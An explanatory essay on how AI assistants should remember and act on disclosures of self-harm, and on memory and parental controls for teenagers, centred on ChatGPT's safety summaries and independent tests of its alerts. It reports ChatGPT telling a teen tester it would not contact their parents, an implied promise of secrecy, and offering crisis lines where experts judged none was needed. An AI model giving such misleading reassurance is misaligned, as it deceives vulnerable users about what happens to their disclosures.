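Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long exchanges with ChatGPT. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. His mother, Maria, told NBC News that the chatbot knew he was planning to kill himself and failed to act, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

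OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court has combined several such cases into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. By August 2026 the company faced "a string of lawsuits" over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment, because first filings often leave out much of what happened.

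If the Raine family is right, OpenAI already had the warning signs and failed to act on them, so a longer memory would not have fixed the problem. A company also has to decide what should change when its assistant remembers a warning sign.

### How long the risk lasts

*Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) combined the results of 177 studies. It estimated that about 16% of patients harmed themselves again within a year of a hospital visit for self-harm. About 1.6% were estimated to have died by suicide within a year, and 3.9% within five years.

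The risk of suicide after a hospital visit for self-harm is highest in the first month. *Suicide following presentation to hospital for non-fatal self-harm* (Geulayov et al., 2019) followed nearly 50,000 patients of five English hospitals. Their suicide rate in the first month was about three and a half times the average for the first year, which was more than 50 times the general population's rate.

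The high risk in the first month is a good reason to remember a recent episode for at least that long. No later date marks a return to normal risk, so any expiry date is a compromise. But about 96% of the patients in the first review had not died by suicide after five years, and keeping a note on all of them for that long would burden many people to help a few.

Both sets of figures describe people who went to hospital. Many teenagers who cut themselves never go to hospital, and their risk of suicide is probably lower. The studies also didn't cover people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but have not acted on them, so a company can't take a time limit directly from this research.

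### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, can carry a warning like Tuesday's into later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT consults them only if a later conversation raises a serious concern. ChatGPT can then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. The notes expire after a period that OpenAI has not published. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it.

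Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using information from earlier conversations for safety, and neither does opening a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may still use such information there. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the company may also keep the temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety. There is a good argument for this design, since someone planning suicide might choose a temporary chat to talk about it. But users who don't read the help pages will probably assume that a temporary chat uses nothing from earlier conversations.

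OpenAI tested the summaries on deliberately difficult conversations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Within a single long conversation, the wider set of updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

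These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline rate. If "39%" is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40 safe responses in 100 to about 56, or from 70 to about 97. The first result would still leave nearly half of the dangerous cases with an unsafe response.

OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but only 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, the factuality average could mean that most notes had a small flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth was entirely wrong. The second possibility would be much worse for the people the notes describe.

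The announcement doesn't give the share of users who have a safety summary, or how often ChatGPT writes one about someone who was never in danger. It also doesn't specify whether deleting a chat deletes the summary made from it, or whether the system treats a 14-year-old differently from an adult. OpenAI could publish all of this without helping anyone evade the safeguards.

### Tests of alerts to parents

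If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parent after trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. Adults can choose a "trusted contact" whom OpenAI may alert to concerns about suicide. OpenAI has not explained whether safety summaries influence these alerts.

Two groups tested the alerts between July and October 2026. Common Sense Media's research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which compares ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, ran a smaller test in four countries. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the smaller test's design and results. All the accounts in the table belonged to simulated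 teenagers and were linked to a parent's account.

| Test | Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US accounts | More than a dozen, free | Explicit disclosures, for under 5 minutes to an hour | None |
| US account before the August launch | One, aged 13 | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, after three hours and three days |
| US account after the launch | One, aged 13 | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour |
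| Four countries | One each in the US, Canada, UK and Ireland, aged 13, free | 30 questions each on eating disorders, drugs and self-harm, then follow-ups | One in the UK, two in Ireland |

For the first test, the Institute invented four teenagers, including a 14-year-old who has an abusive father and asks for a plan to end her life. Testers played each teenager on several new accounts for different lengths of time to find out how long it took to trigger an alert, but none of these accounts triggered one. The two accounts that did had weeks of earlier prompts about mental health. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

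If this is right, a teenager who has only asked for help with homework gets the least protection when they first mention suicide. But the evidence is weak, because the accounts that produced alerts had also sent far more messages, which gave the system more chances to send an alert. Those accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis resource, or about one in 200. Suppose every such prompt had the same one-in-200 chance of causing an alert, regardless of account age, and the new accounts sent 240 of them in total (the assessment does not give the number). There would still be about a 30% chance that no parent received an alert from the new accounts.

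The test in four countries gives more direct evidence that a warning does not always require a long history. The researchers linked the accounts at least a day before they began testing, and none had weeks of sensitive history. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers checked for at least five more days. Four accounts are too few to show whether the country made the difference or the reviewers simply reached different decisions.

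Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports another explanation OpenAI gave for the Institute's results. Linking two accounts can take several hours because the company checks that it is connecting the teenager to the right adult. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. OpenAI also objected that much of the testing came before its family controls had fully launched. The Institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than the necessary three hours, but others had been linked for longer, and it stood by its findings.

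The delay could explain some of the missing alerts, but not those in the US and Canada, where none had arrived after a full day. Alerts about disordered eating only began on September 10, so earlier conversations about it could not have triggered one.

Neither group could tell whether the software had missed a conversation or a reviewer had decided against an alert. The alerts that did arrive after the launch did not include the date or time of the conversation that prompted them, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened last night or last week.

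### Why most flags would be wrong

A company might reasonably wait for repeated signs before it contacts a parent, because a single flag is usually a false alarm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly passed over 99% of everyone else (its specificity), about 88% of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI has not published these rates for its own detector, so the ones used here are assumed, and fairly generous.

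In a week with a million users, 1,500 show these signs. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which adds 9,985 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The detector wrongly flags only one safe user in a hundred, but there are so many safe users that false positives outnumber correct flags by seven to one. A specificity of 99.9% would raise the share of correct flags to about 57%. OpenAI notes that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives. The 0.15% prevalence estimate is also uncertain, and OpenAI says its estimates may change materially.

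False flags accumulate, which affects how long a note should last. If a safe user has a 1% chance of a false flag each week, and the weeks are independent, about 41% of safe users would have a false note after a year if notes were permanent. If notes expired after four weeks, only about 4% would have one at any time. In reality, the same people would probably set off the detector repeatedly, for instance because they write crime novels or work in a hospital, so fewer people would be affected, but each more often.

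It also shows why a note can be useful even if it is probably wrong. Suppose the detector later examines a new conversation from each of the 11,335 flagged users, and those who were at risk still are. It would flag 1,215 of the 1,350 people at risk but only about 100 of the others, so about 92% of these second flags would be right. This supports OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT should consult a safety summary only when the new conversation itself raises a concern. A second flag would be much less informative for the crime novelist, because it would have the same innocent cause as the first.

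If an assistant's suspicion that a user is suicidal is probably wrong, its note should record what the user wrote and when, for example "On 4 December, wrote that everyone would be better off without them." That sentence stays accurate even if the user was quoting a song, and a later model or reviewer can reassess it. The note should not use labels such as "suicidal" or "high suicide risk", which present a guess as a fact about the person.

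How the assistant responds to a flag should depend on how reliable the flag is. Even when only about one flag in eight is right, the assistant can ask whether the user is safe, offer a crisis line or withhold the details of a method, because these do little harm to someone who is fine. But a teenager who sees a hotline every time may stop reading it, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD for which the institute's experts thought none was needed.

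Calling a parent or suspending an account can do serious harm if the conversation was flagged by mistake, so a person should review it first. Reviewers will still disagree with one another. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's answers to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Stigma, secrecy and silence

People who have been suicidal often find that others treat them as fragile long afterwards, and an assistant that keeps a note about it could do the same. A nurse who has described a terrible month and later asks about overdoses for work could get a worse answer than a colleague would, and would not know why. OpenAI would reply that ChatGPT ignores the note unless there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without safety summaries, but the problem would arise in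 less ordinary conversations, like the nurse's.

The nurse could not correct the note either, because the announcement describes no way for users to read one. A violent partner could find these notes on the memory page, and a user set on getting dangerous information could delete them there first. These are real arguments for keeping the notes off that page, but they don't justify keeping quiet about the practice. The assistant can tell the user about the note in the conversation that prompts it, where the disclosure is already on the screen.

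Falsely reassuring a user about secrecy is worse than saying nothing about it. A tester from the Youth AI Safety Institute used a ChatGPT account registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent, with alerts on. ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact their parents. That may be literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers make the decision rather than the chatbot, but a teenager would take it as a promise of secrecy.

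The most serious objection is that people will stop talking. Three of the disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed already told assistants less because they were thinking of the company behind them. If teenagers learn that a disclosure can reach their parents, some will say nothing the next time, and the assistant will not be able to suggest a crisis line. One can reply that teenagers would feel more betrayed by an alert they had not expected, and that a note that leads only to gentler questions gives them little reason to hide. Both replies are plausible, but we don't know how many people would stop disclosing. This is another reason to keep alerts rare and explain them in advance.

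### No record, a safety plan or an expiring note

A company could keep no record of suicide risk and instead train its assistant to ask users whether they are thinking about hurting themselves. Asking doesn't require memory, and it reveals how the user feels now, which an old note can't do. But the assistant has to notice that it should ask. Common Sense Media found in an earlier test that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI missed warning signs in teenagers' conversations about mental health. The Youth AI Safety Institute also reported that nearly all of ChatGPT's answers to crisis prompts contained a question before the August launch, but only 13% did afterwards.

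The user could instead save a safety plan, a short list that people at risk usually write with a clinician. It covers their warning signs, ways to cope, places and people that distract them, people they can ask for help, and ways to make their surroundings safer. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) studied patients at American emergency departments for veterans. About 3% of those who made a plan and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5% of those who received the usual care. The calls may have helped as much as the plan, and the study did not test plans written with a chatbot.

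A saved plan is well suited to an assistant's memory because the user writes it, can read and change it, and has plainly agreed to its storage. On a bad night, the assistant can say "You wrote that calling your aunt helps", which is more useful than a general reminder that help exists. But many people in danger will never make a plan, and anyone who picks up an unlocked phone could read a saved one.

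An expiring note like OpenAI's covers people who would never make a plan, including those who have turned memory off. It is also the option most likely to be wrong about someone, and the user has the least control over it.

These methods work best together. The assistant should ask about present danger whenever it sees a sign of it, and offer to help with a plan once the user is calm. It should write an expiring note only after a recent and serious sign, such as self-harm in the past few weeks or a stated wish to die, and tell the user when it does. Thirty days is a reasonable lifetime for the note, since it covers the month in which the hospital studies found the highest risk and limits the number of false notes. A new serious sign would restart the period. No study has tested this limit for chatbots, and a company with data on when users return in distress should use it to choose a better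 limit.

### What to remember about Maya's self-harm

Maya cut herself last spring, and it is now December. When she mentions it, the assistant should first ask whether she has hurt herself since and whether she ever thinks about suicide. If she answers no to both and nothing else suggests danger, it should not write a saved memory or a safety note, and nobody should alert her parents. The episode then stays only in the chat history. The assistant can offer to help her write a safety plan for bad days. If she wants to save the plan, the assistant should give her the same warning about her unlocked phone.

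If she says that she cut herself this week, the assistant should ask whether she is hurt and whether she wants to die. It should give her a crisis line and encourage her to tell an adult she trusts. It should also say that it will keep a short safety note for 30 days, and that OpenAI may alert her parent if reviewers think she is in serious danger. The note could read "4 December: wrote that she cut herself this week. Said she does not want to die." The note should leave out her medication, her sexuality and her brother, even if she was upset about one of them. Any alert should give the time of the conversation and the concern about self-harm, so that her parent can act without learning what else she said.

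Maya might then write that she was only joking and ask the assistant to forget it. A tester from the Youth AI Safety Institute did this after telling ChatGPT about hearing voices and going three days without sleep. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also suggested speaking to an adult. The Institute recommends treating such a request as a safety event in its own right. The assistant should delete the episode from its ordinary memory of Maya, because she has the right to decide what shapes the everyday answers she gets. But people often take back a frightening admission out of embarrassment, so the assistant should tell her that the safety note will remain until it expires and ask her once more whether she is safe tonight.

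## Minors, uncertain age and parents

The rules for Maya so far depend on the assistant knowing that she is 16. Usually it knows only the date of birth someone typed when they opened the account, and a 12-year-old can enter any year. A child who registers as an adult gets an adult's memory settings and has no linked parent to receive an alert.

### Declared and predicted age

ChatGPT uses both a declared age, which the user gives, and a predicted age, which software estimates from how the account is used. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the declared age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user discusses. If the software classifies a user as probably under 18, it moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an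 adult's date of birth.

An adult whom OpenAI mistakenly treats as under 18 can verify their age with Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Google also estimates whether users are over or under 18, according to its *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*.

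Predicting a child's age more accurately requires more data about the child. Software can classify an account with months of chats about homework and puberty more easily than one opened yesterday, so a company that wants accurate ages has a reason to keep data that data-protection law requires it to minimise. Memory strengthens that incentive, because a note such as "is in year 8" is strong evidence of age. A child who keeps memory off and uses temporary chats, as a careful parent might advise, could be harder to recognise as a child.

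The Youth AI Safety Institute, however, found a failure that a lack of data does not explain. Its testers registered several ChatGPT accounts to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school coursework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age in its answers, but it never moved an account to the teen version or asked for verification. A parent who saw an answer that mentioned the age could easily assume that the teen protections were on.

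In this test, a plain statement of age was not enough to get the account reclassified. The test can't show that ChatGPT never reclassifies anyone, because seven days may be too short for a system that looks at usage over time, and few real teenagers send 1,000 prompts in a week. OpenAI promised in *Building towards age prediction*, an earlier account of its plans, to default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about someone's age. That promise would seem to cover an account registered to a 19-year-old whose user says she is 13.

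Acting on what users say about their age would identify some children without further profiling. It would also misclassify some adults, such as novelists writing in a child's voice and parents who lend their account to a child. Since most accounts registered to adults belong to adults, even a fairly good detector could move more adults than minors to the settings for minors, just as most flags for suicide risk would be false alarms. These errors are acceptable if an adult loses a few features until they verify their age, but not if the assistant also erases everything it remembered about them.

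The company can also limit the data it keeps. The age system needs to store only its conclusion, the date and whether the user has verified their age. It can leave out the evidence for that conclusion, such as a question about starting periods, and none of that evidence should enter the assistant's memory.

### Memories on a reclassified account

When ChatGPT moves an adult account into the teen version, the account stays active and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. OpenAI does not explain what happens to memories ChatGPT formed while it treated the user as an adult. Those memories could undermine the new protections. A note such as "19-year-old student, wants to lose weight before summer" would give the model a false age and a goal to support, even though OpenAI had just decided that the user was probably a child.

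The company should correct any remembered age immediately and pause the use of sensitive notes, but not delete them yet. If the user verifies that they are an adult, the company should restore all the notes. If they don't within 30 days, the assistant should ask them, inside the account, which paused notes they want to keep under the teen rules, and delete the rest. Allergy notes should stay in use throughout, because a nut allergy is dangerous whatever the user's age. Safety summaries should also continue. If a parent links to the account later, the company should not tell them what was in the paused notes.

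ChatGPT's terms don't allow users under 13. If a user turns out to be that young, the company should delete the memory and close the account, keeping only what it needs to protect a child in danger or to meet a legal duty.

OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic transition to an adult account, which the company is still rolling out. The user and any linked parent get about a week's notice. The parental link then ends, alerts to the parent stop, and other settings stay as they were. If memory was on, it would presumably stay on and still contain whatever the user confided at 13.

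During the week's notice, the assistant could show Maya the sensitive notes from before her birthday and let her choose which to keep as an adult. It should stop using the others but wait 90 days before deleting them, in case she misses the first message. The notice to her parent should mention only that the link is ending.

Mistaking a minor for an adult is more dangerous than the reverse. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, her parent stops receiving alerts, and only she can complete the age check that would restore the teen protections. A prediction that a user is a minor should therefore be enough to pause sensitive memories, but OpenAI should end a minor's protections only once the birthday on the account or a verified age shows that the user is 18.

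### What teenagers get now

ChatGPT has the same memory defaults for everyone from 13 to 17, with memory on in most places. The Youth AI Safety Institute found no differences at all between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The institute's *Gemini with Teen Protections* similarly criticizes Google because Gemini treats all teenagers the same.

Gemini's memory is much more restricted for minors, however. Google does not let users under 18 save information about themselves, and it limits *Personal Intelligence*, which draws on past chats and connected apps, to adults. But Google's October 2026 privacy notice makes memory depend on "eligibility" without giving an age.

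In some countries, children under 13 can use Gemini if a parent turns it on through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. Google does not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. These children cannot use Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to an account. When other users turn that setting off, Google keeps their chats for 72 hours, and Gemini uses only the last 24 hours as context. If the same limits apply to children, Gemini cannot draw on anything a child told it more than a day earlier.

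Meta appears to have no published memory rule for teenagers who use Meta AI. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would not train its models on Copilot chats from signed-in users under 18. That limit is useful, but it doesn't settle what Copilot may remember between chats. Anthropic's consumer terms restrict Claude to adults, so Claude has no teen settings, and a 15-year-old who gives a false age gets the adult defaults until Anthropic notices.

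### Choosing a default for each age

A company has roughly four options for what an assistant remembers about a young user. With session-only memory, the assistant uses what the child has said in the current conversation, and the transcript disappears soon afterwards. With memory off, the assistant makes no notes and doesn't consult old chats, but the user can still reopen them. Schoolwork-only memory keeps notes about subjects, current topics and preferred kinds of explanation. Full memory can include anything the company's general rules allow.

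Session-only memory best protects a child from a parent, sibling or classmate who picks up the child's phone. But the child can't return to a half-finished essay, and if they described being manipulated by an adult, that conversation may be gone. Turning memory off avoids both problems because the transcript remains, but someone else could find it.

Schoolwork-only memory lets an assistant continue with fractions where it left off, which is the part of memory most young users would notice. But notes about schoolwork can still reveal sensitive information, such as "needs extra time because of depression" or "writing an essay on coming out". The safest design gives the assistant a short form with fields for school year, subject, topic and format, and no space for free text. Of the five facts about Maya, only her liking for diagrams fits this form.

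The table gives a reasonable default for each age, subject to national rules on when a parent has to consent.

| Age | Default | What the user can add |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Session-only | Schoolwork-only memory, if a parent agrees |
| 13 to 15 | Memory off | Schoolwork-only memory |
| 16 to 17 | Schoolwork-only memory, but off in England until they choose it | Full memory, with sensitive facts saved only on request |

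Users of any age should be able to save an allergy or an access need, such as "uses a screen reader", with a parent's agreement if they are under 13. Otherwise the defaults would take away the benefit that disabled adults valued most in their interviews with Taheri and colleagues.

No study has compared these defaults, and age is a crude measure of maturity. Some 14-year-olds would manage a full memory better than some adults. Stricter settings also give teenagers a reason to lie about their age. A teenager who finds the teen version too forgetful can open a new account claiming to be 19, and the Institute's evidence suggests that the false age may well go unnoticed, leaving them with full memory and no alerts. This is a reason to offer full memory at 16 instead of 18.

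### Four powers a parent could have

Parental control over an assistant's memory can mean switching the memory off, reading it, deleting from it, or receiving an alert when something in a conversation suggests danger. Each of these powers affects the teenager differently, and a parent can have one without the others.

In ChatGPT, a linked parent can turn off the use of saved memories, and the teenager cannot turn it back on while the accounts are linked. According to OpenAI, this also turns off the use of chat history, where both settings exist. The old chats remain, so ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the parent turns memory back on. The parent learns nothing about the teenager by using this control, but it can still hurt a teenager who relies on memory, for instance to avoid explaining a disability again.

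OpenAI does not let a parent read a teenager's conversations or delete individual memories. The one exception is that if the parent turns off the Health feature, OpenAI deletes any health data synced from outside sources. A parent with a general power to delete could remove a teenager's safety plan, or the teenager's own account of how that parent treats them.

Parents can be alerted to a problem without seeing the conversation. ChatGPT can send alerts about self-harm, disordered eating, or the closure of an account over conversations about violence. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. The parent is notified if the teenager does this, so a teenager who wants more privacy can't unlink without the parent knowing.

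Parental controls work only if parents know that their child uses the product and set up the link. Torney told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, most families have gained little from parental controls on social media, and people often leave these controls unused or find them confusing. The defaults will therefore matter more than the controls for most teenagers.

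### Whether parents should be able to read it

Parents have a serious case for access. They are responsible for the child, legally and otherwise, and they know things an assistant doesn't, such as whether "Uncle Dave" is really an uncle. A child who is being exploited often doesn't recognise it, so a system that waits for the child to ask for help may wait too long. A parent could also spot a false note in the assistant's memory. A company that refuses parents access still lets its own reviewers read some of the same conversations, which many parents would find hard to accept.

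Doctors have faced the same question for decades. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), Victoria Gillick challenged government guidance that allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to give girls under 16 contraceptive advice without telling their parents. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the challenge by three to two. The court held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make the decision. English doctors call this Gillick competence and judge it separately for each decision, so a 14-year-old might be competent to consent to a vaccination but not to refuse major surgery.

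A young person's right to confidentiality depends largely on their competence to make their own decisions. In *Axon* (2006), the High Court refused to give parents a right to know when their child sought advice about sexual matters. But the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows them to share information without consent to protect a young person from serious harm, and says they should usually share information about sexual activity involving a child under 13.

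The United States has no single equivalent, because each state decides which care minors can consent to. In Texas, a minor can consent alone to counselling for suicide prevention, addiction or abuse, but the counsellor may tell the parents even without the minor's permission. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, generally lets parents see a child's medical records. It makes an exception if the provider reasonably believes that the parent abuses the child or that access could endanger the child.

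None of these rules binds a chatbot. It can't judge competence as a doctor can in person, and it may not even know the user's age. But it can follow the same steps in the same order: keep the disclosure private, encourage the young person to tell a parent, and override their wishes only to prevent serious harm.

Medicine also offers the closest evidence on whether teenagers stop talking when they expect adults to find out. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of an imagined doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality, and others heard no mention of it. The promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%, and the share who would return from 53% to 67%. Among students who heard a promise, 72% would return if it was unconditional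 and 62% if the doctor explained its limits, which is still more than the 53% among those who heard no promise. The students were reacting to a recording, not a real visit, and they may trust software differently.

A parent who learns from the assistant's memory that their teenager is gay or bisexual can do harm that no later correction repairs. *Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Youth and Their Families* (D'Augelli, Hershberger and Pilkington, 1998) surveyed young gay, lesbian and bisexual people who lived at home. Those whose families knew their orientation reported more verbal and physical abuse from relatives, and more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, than those whose families didn't. *Family Rejection as a Predictor of Negative Health Outcomes* (Ryan, Huebner and colleagues, 2009) found that young adults whose families had strongly rejected them were 8.4 times as likely to report a suicide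 attempt as those who had faced little or no rejection.

Both studies are small and rely on participants' memories, so they can't establish how much of the harm rejection caused. Many parents respond with love. But an assistant can't tell in advance how a teenager's parents will respond, while the teenager usually has some idea. That is a strong reason to let her decide whether to tell them.

### One rule and three cases

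These arguments suggest that a parent should be able to switch memory off but not read it or delete from it. If a trained reviewer believes a child is in serious danger, the company should tell an adult who can protect the child, reveal only what that adult needs in order to act, and never choose someone the child has identified as the source of the danger.

In the US, COPPA requires one exception by giving the parent of a child under 13 the right to review and delete the information a service has collected from the child. The company can't refuse these requests, but it can store very little about the child, which is another argument for session-only memory for children under 13.

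Maya's bisexuality is not a danger, so the company tells nobody about it, and her parents can switch off the memory without learning what was in it. The rule is harder to apply if she becomes suicidal because she fears their reaction. Her parent may then need to know that she is at risk tonight, but not why. Before any alert goes out, the assistant should warn Maya that a worried parent will ask for the reason, and help her think about what she wants to say.

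In the second case, an 11-year-old tells an assistant that his football coach sends him gifts, asks for photos and wants him to keep this secret. The boy likes the coach and doesn't want anyone to know. Confidentiality would protect only the coach, and a boy of 11 is unlikely to understand what he is keeping secret. The reviewer should tell a parent that the coach may be trying to exploit him. The parent doesn't need to know anything else the boy has told the assistant.

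Present systems might not do this. OpenAI's list of dangers that trigger parental alerts doesn't include grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. In the 2025 tests that Torney described, a tester using an account registered to a 14-year-old girl told Meta AI about sexual contact with a teacher. Meta AI asked whether she liked her grade or her tutor more, and did not suggest telling anyone. Meta has since changed its teen safeguards, but the exchange shows that a chatbot can follow the details of such a story without recognizing it as abuse.

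The boy's case also shows a weakness in session-only memory, because the transcript might be deleted before anyone could use it. Once a reviewer identifies a likely crime against a child, the company should keep the relevant messages under restricted access. When an online service learns of an apparent attempt to entice a child, US law already requires the service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the report's contents for a year.

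In the third case, a 15-year-old writes that her father beats her and that she has thought about killing herself. Her father is also the parent linked to her account. A character in the Youth AI Safety Institute's alert tests was in nearly the same position, and wrote that if ChatGPT contacted her father, "he will def kill me right now". No alert went out in that test, but one that worked as designed could have gone to her father.

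Under the rule, the father receives nothing, and the reviewer contacts someone else. ChatGPT doesn't make that easy, because a teenager can link to only one parent and the "trusted contact" feature is for adults. A company that sends alerts about a minor should let the minor name a second adult when the accounts are linked, and decide in advance when its reviewers will call child-protection or emergency services. It should do both even if the father is the only person who has asked for alerts.

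The assistant must also remember not to contact the father. If it forgets, next month's alert will go to his phone. This instruction belongs with the safety summary, hidden from the memory page, and should read "Do not alert linked parent" without giving the reason. It should not expire after 30 days like the rest of the summary, and the father should not be able to remove it by switching memory off. Only a reviewer should be able to lift it. Some teenagers will invent abuse to keep their parents from finding out about something else, but they gain little because the alert still goes to another adult.

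Before suggesting that the girl unlink her account, the assistant should also warn her that doing so would send her father a notification. It should give her the number of a child-abuse helpline she can call from another phone.

The rule fails if the child never says who is hurting her. So before a reviewer alerts any parent about a child in danger, the assistant should ask the child whether there is an adult at home she feels safe with. If she answers "not really", the reviewer should look outside the home for someone to alert. If she doesn't answer, the reviewer has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of calling the wrong person.

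## Letting users see, correct and delete what is remembered

Even if a company follows all these rules, users will sometimes want to change what its assistant remembers. Maya might stop taking her antidepressant, or regret asking ChatGPT to save the drug's name. OpenAI gives her controls for viewing, correcting and deleting what ChatGPT remembers, but several do less than their names suggest.

### What each control does

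Maya can view her memory summary, which omits some details, or ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. When an answer uses personal information, a list called Sources may appear below it, showing the chat, saved memory, file or email ChatGPT drew on. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped the answer. Maya can therefore use these tools to confirm that ChatGPT remembers her medication, but ChatGPT may still remember it even if none of them mention it.

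She can correct an error by typing into the summary page, editing a saved memory or telling ChatGPT in a chat. Her original message stays in the chat history. On some plans, saved memories also have a version history, which presumably keeps the earlier wording.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button only makes it less likely to bring a fact up, which is what some people want. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) quotes a participant who, after venting to a chatbot, would not want it to raise similar topics next time. But a teenager who wants to hide something could easily think the button removes it. "Mention this less" would be a more accurate label.

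Maya has to delete a saved memory and the chat it came from separately, because deleting one doesn't delete the other. Archiving the chat doesn't delete either. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days.

Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either. The option "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary, but not the chats. Some accounts have a separate switch for chat history. If the user turns that off, OpenAI keeps the saved memories but schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days.

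A temporary chat avoids most of this work, provided the user chooses it in time. Before the first message, they also have to decide whether ChatGPT may use existing memories, and they can't change this later. Either way, the chat creates no new memories. If they save it, however, ChatGPT may use it for memory, even if it began without personalisation. OpenAI may keep its own copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, but some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to other companies, which may keep it longer.

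### Removing Maya's medication from ChatGPT

Suppose Maya has connected her medical records to ChatGPT's Health feature and wants to remove every trace of her antidepressant. No single control does this. She should delete the sources that mention it before the notes ChatGPT saved from them, because ChatGPT could otherwise recreate a note from a chat she hasn't deleted.

1. Open a personalised temporary chat and ask what ChatGPT knows about her medicines. In an ordinary chat, the question would create another transcript about the drug.
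2. Search for the drug's name and for words such as "antidepressant", then delete every chat that mentions it, including archived chats and chats in projects.
3. Delete files that name the drug, such as a photo of a prescription, from projects and from Library or Space, where ChatGPT stores files separately from chats.
4. Remove it from her custom instructions, the standing directions she can write for ChatGPT.
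5. Disconnect any app that contains it, such as a Gmail account with pharmacy receipts.
6. In Health, remove the account that supplied her records, then mark the drug as no longer current under "Current Medications".
7. Delete the drug from the memory summary and from the list of saved memories. She may have to switch to the older version of memory to see that list.
8. Ask again in a new temporary chat a month later.

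If she still takes the drug, she would have to record something false in the sixth step. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes how to mark a medicine as no longer current but not how to delete it from the list. OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days after she removes the account. It may keep a log of the deleted saved memory for up to 30 days. It may keep chats for longer if it has already separated them from her account or needs them for security or legal reasons.

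Few people of any age would complete all eight steps. A better design would need only one request from Maya. The assistant would list every entry that mentions the drug, and she would choose which to delete.

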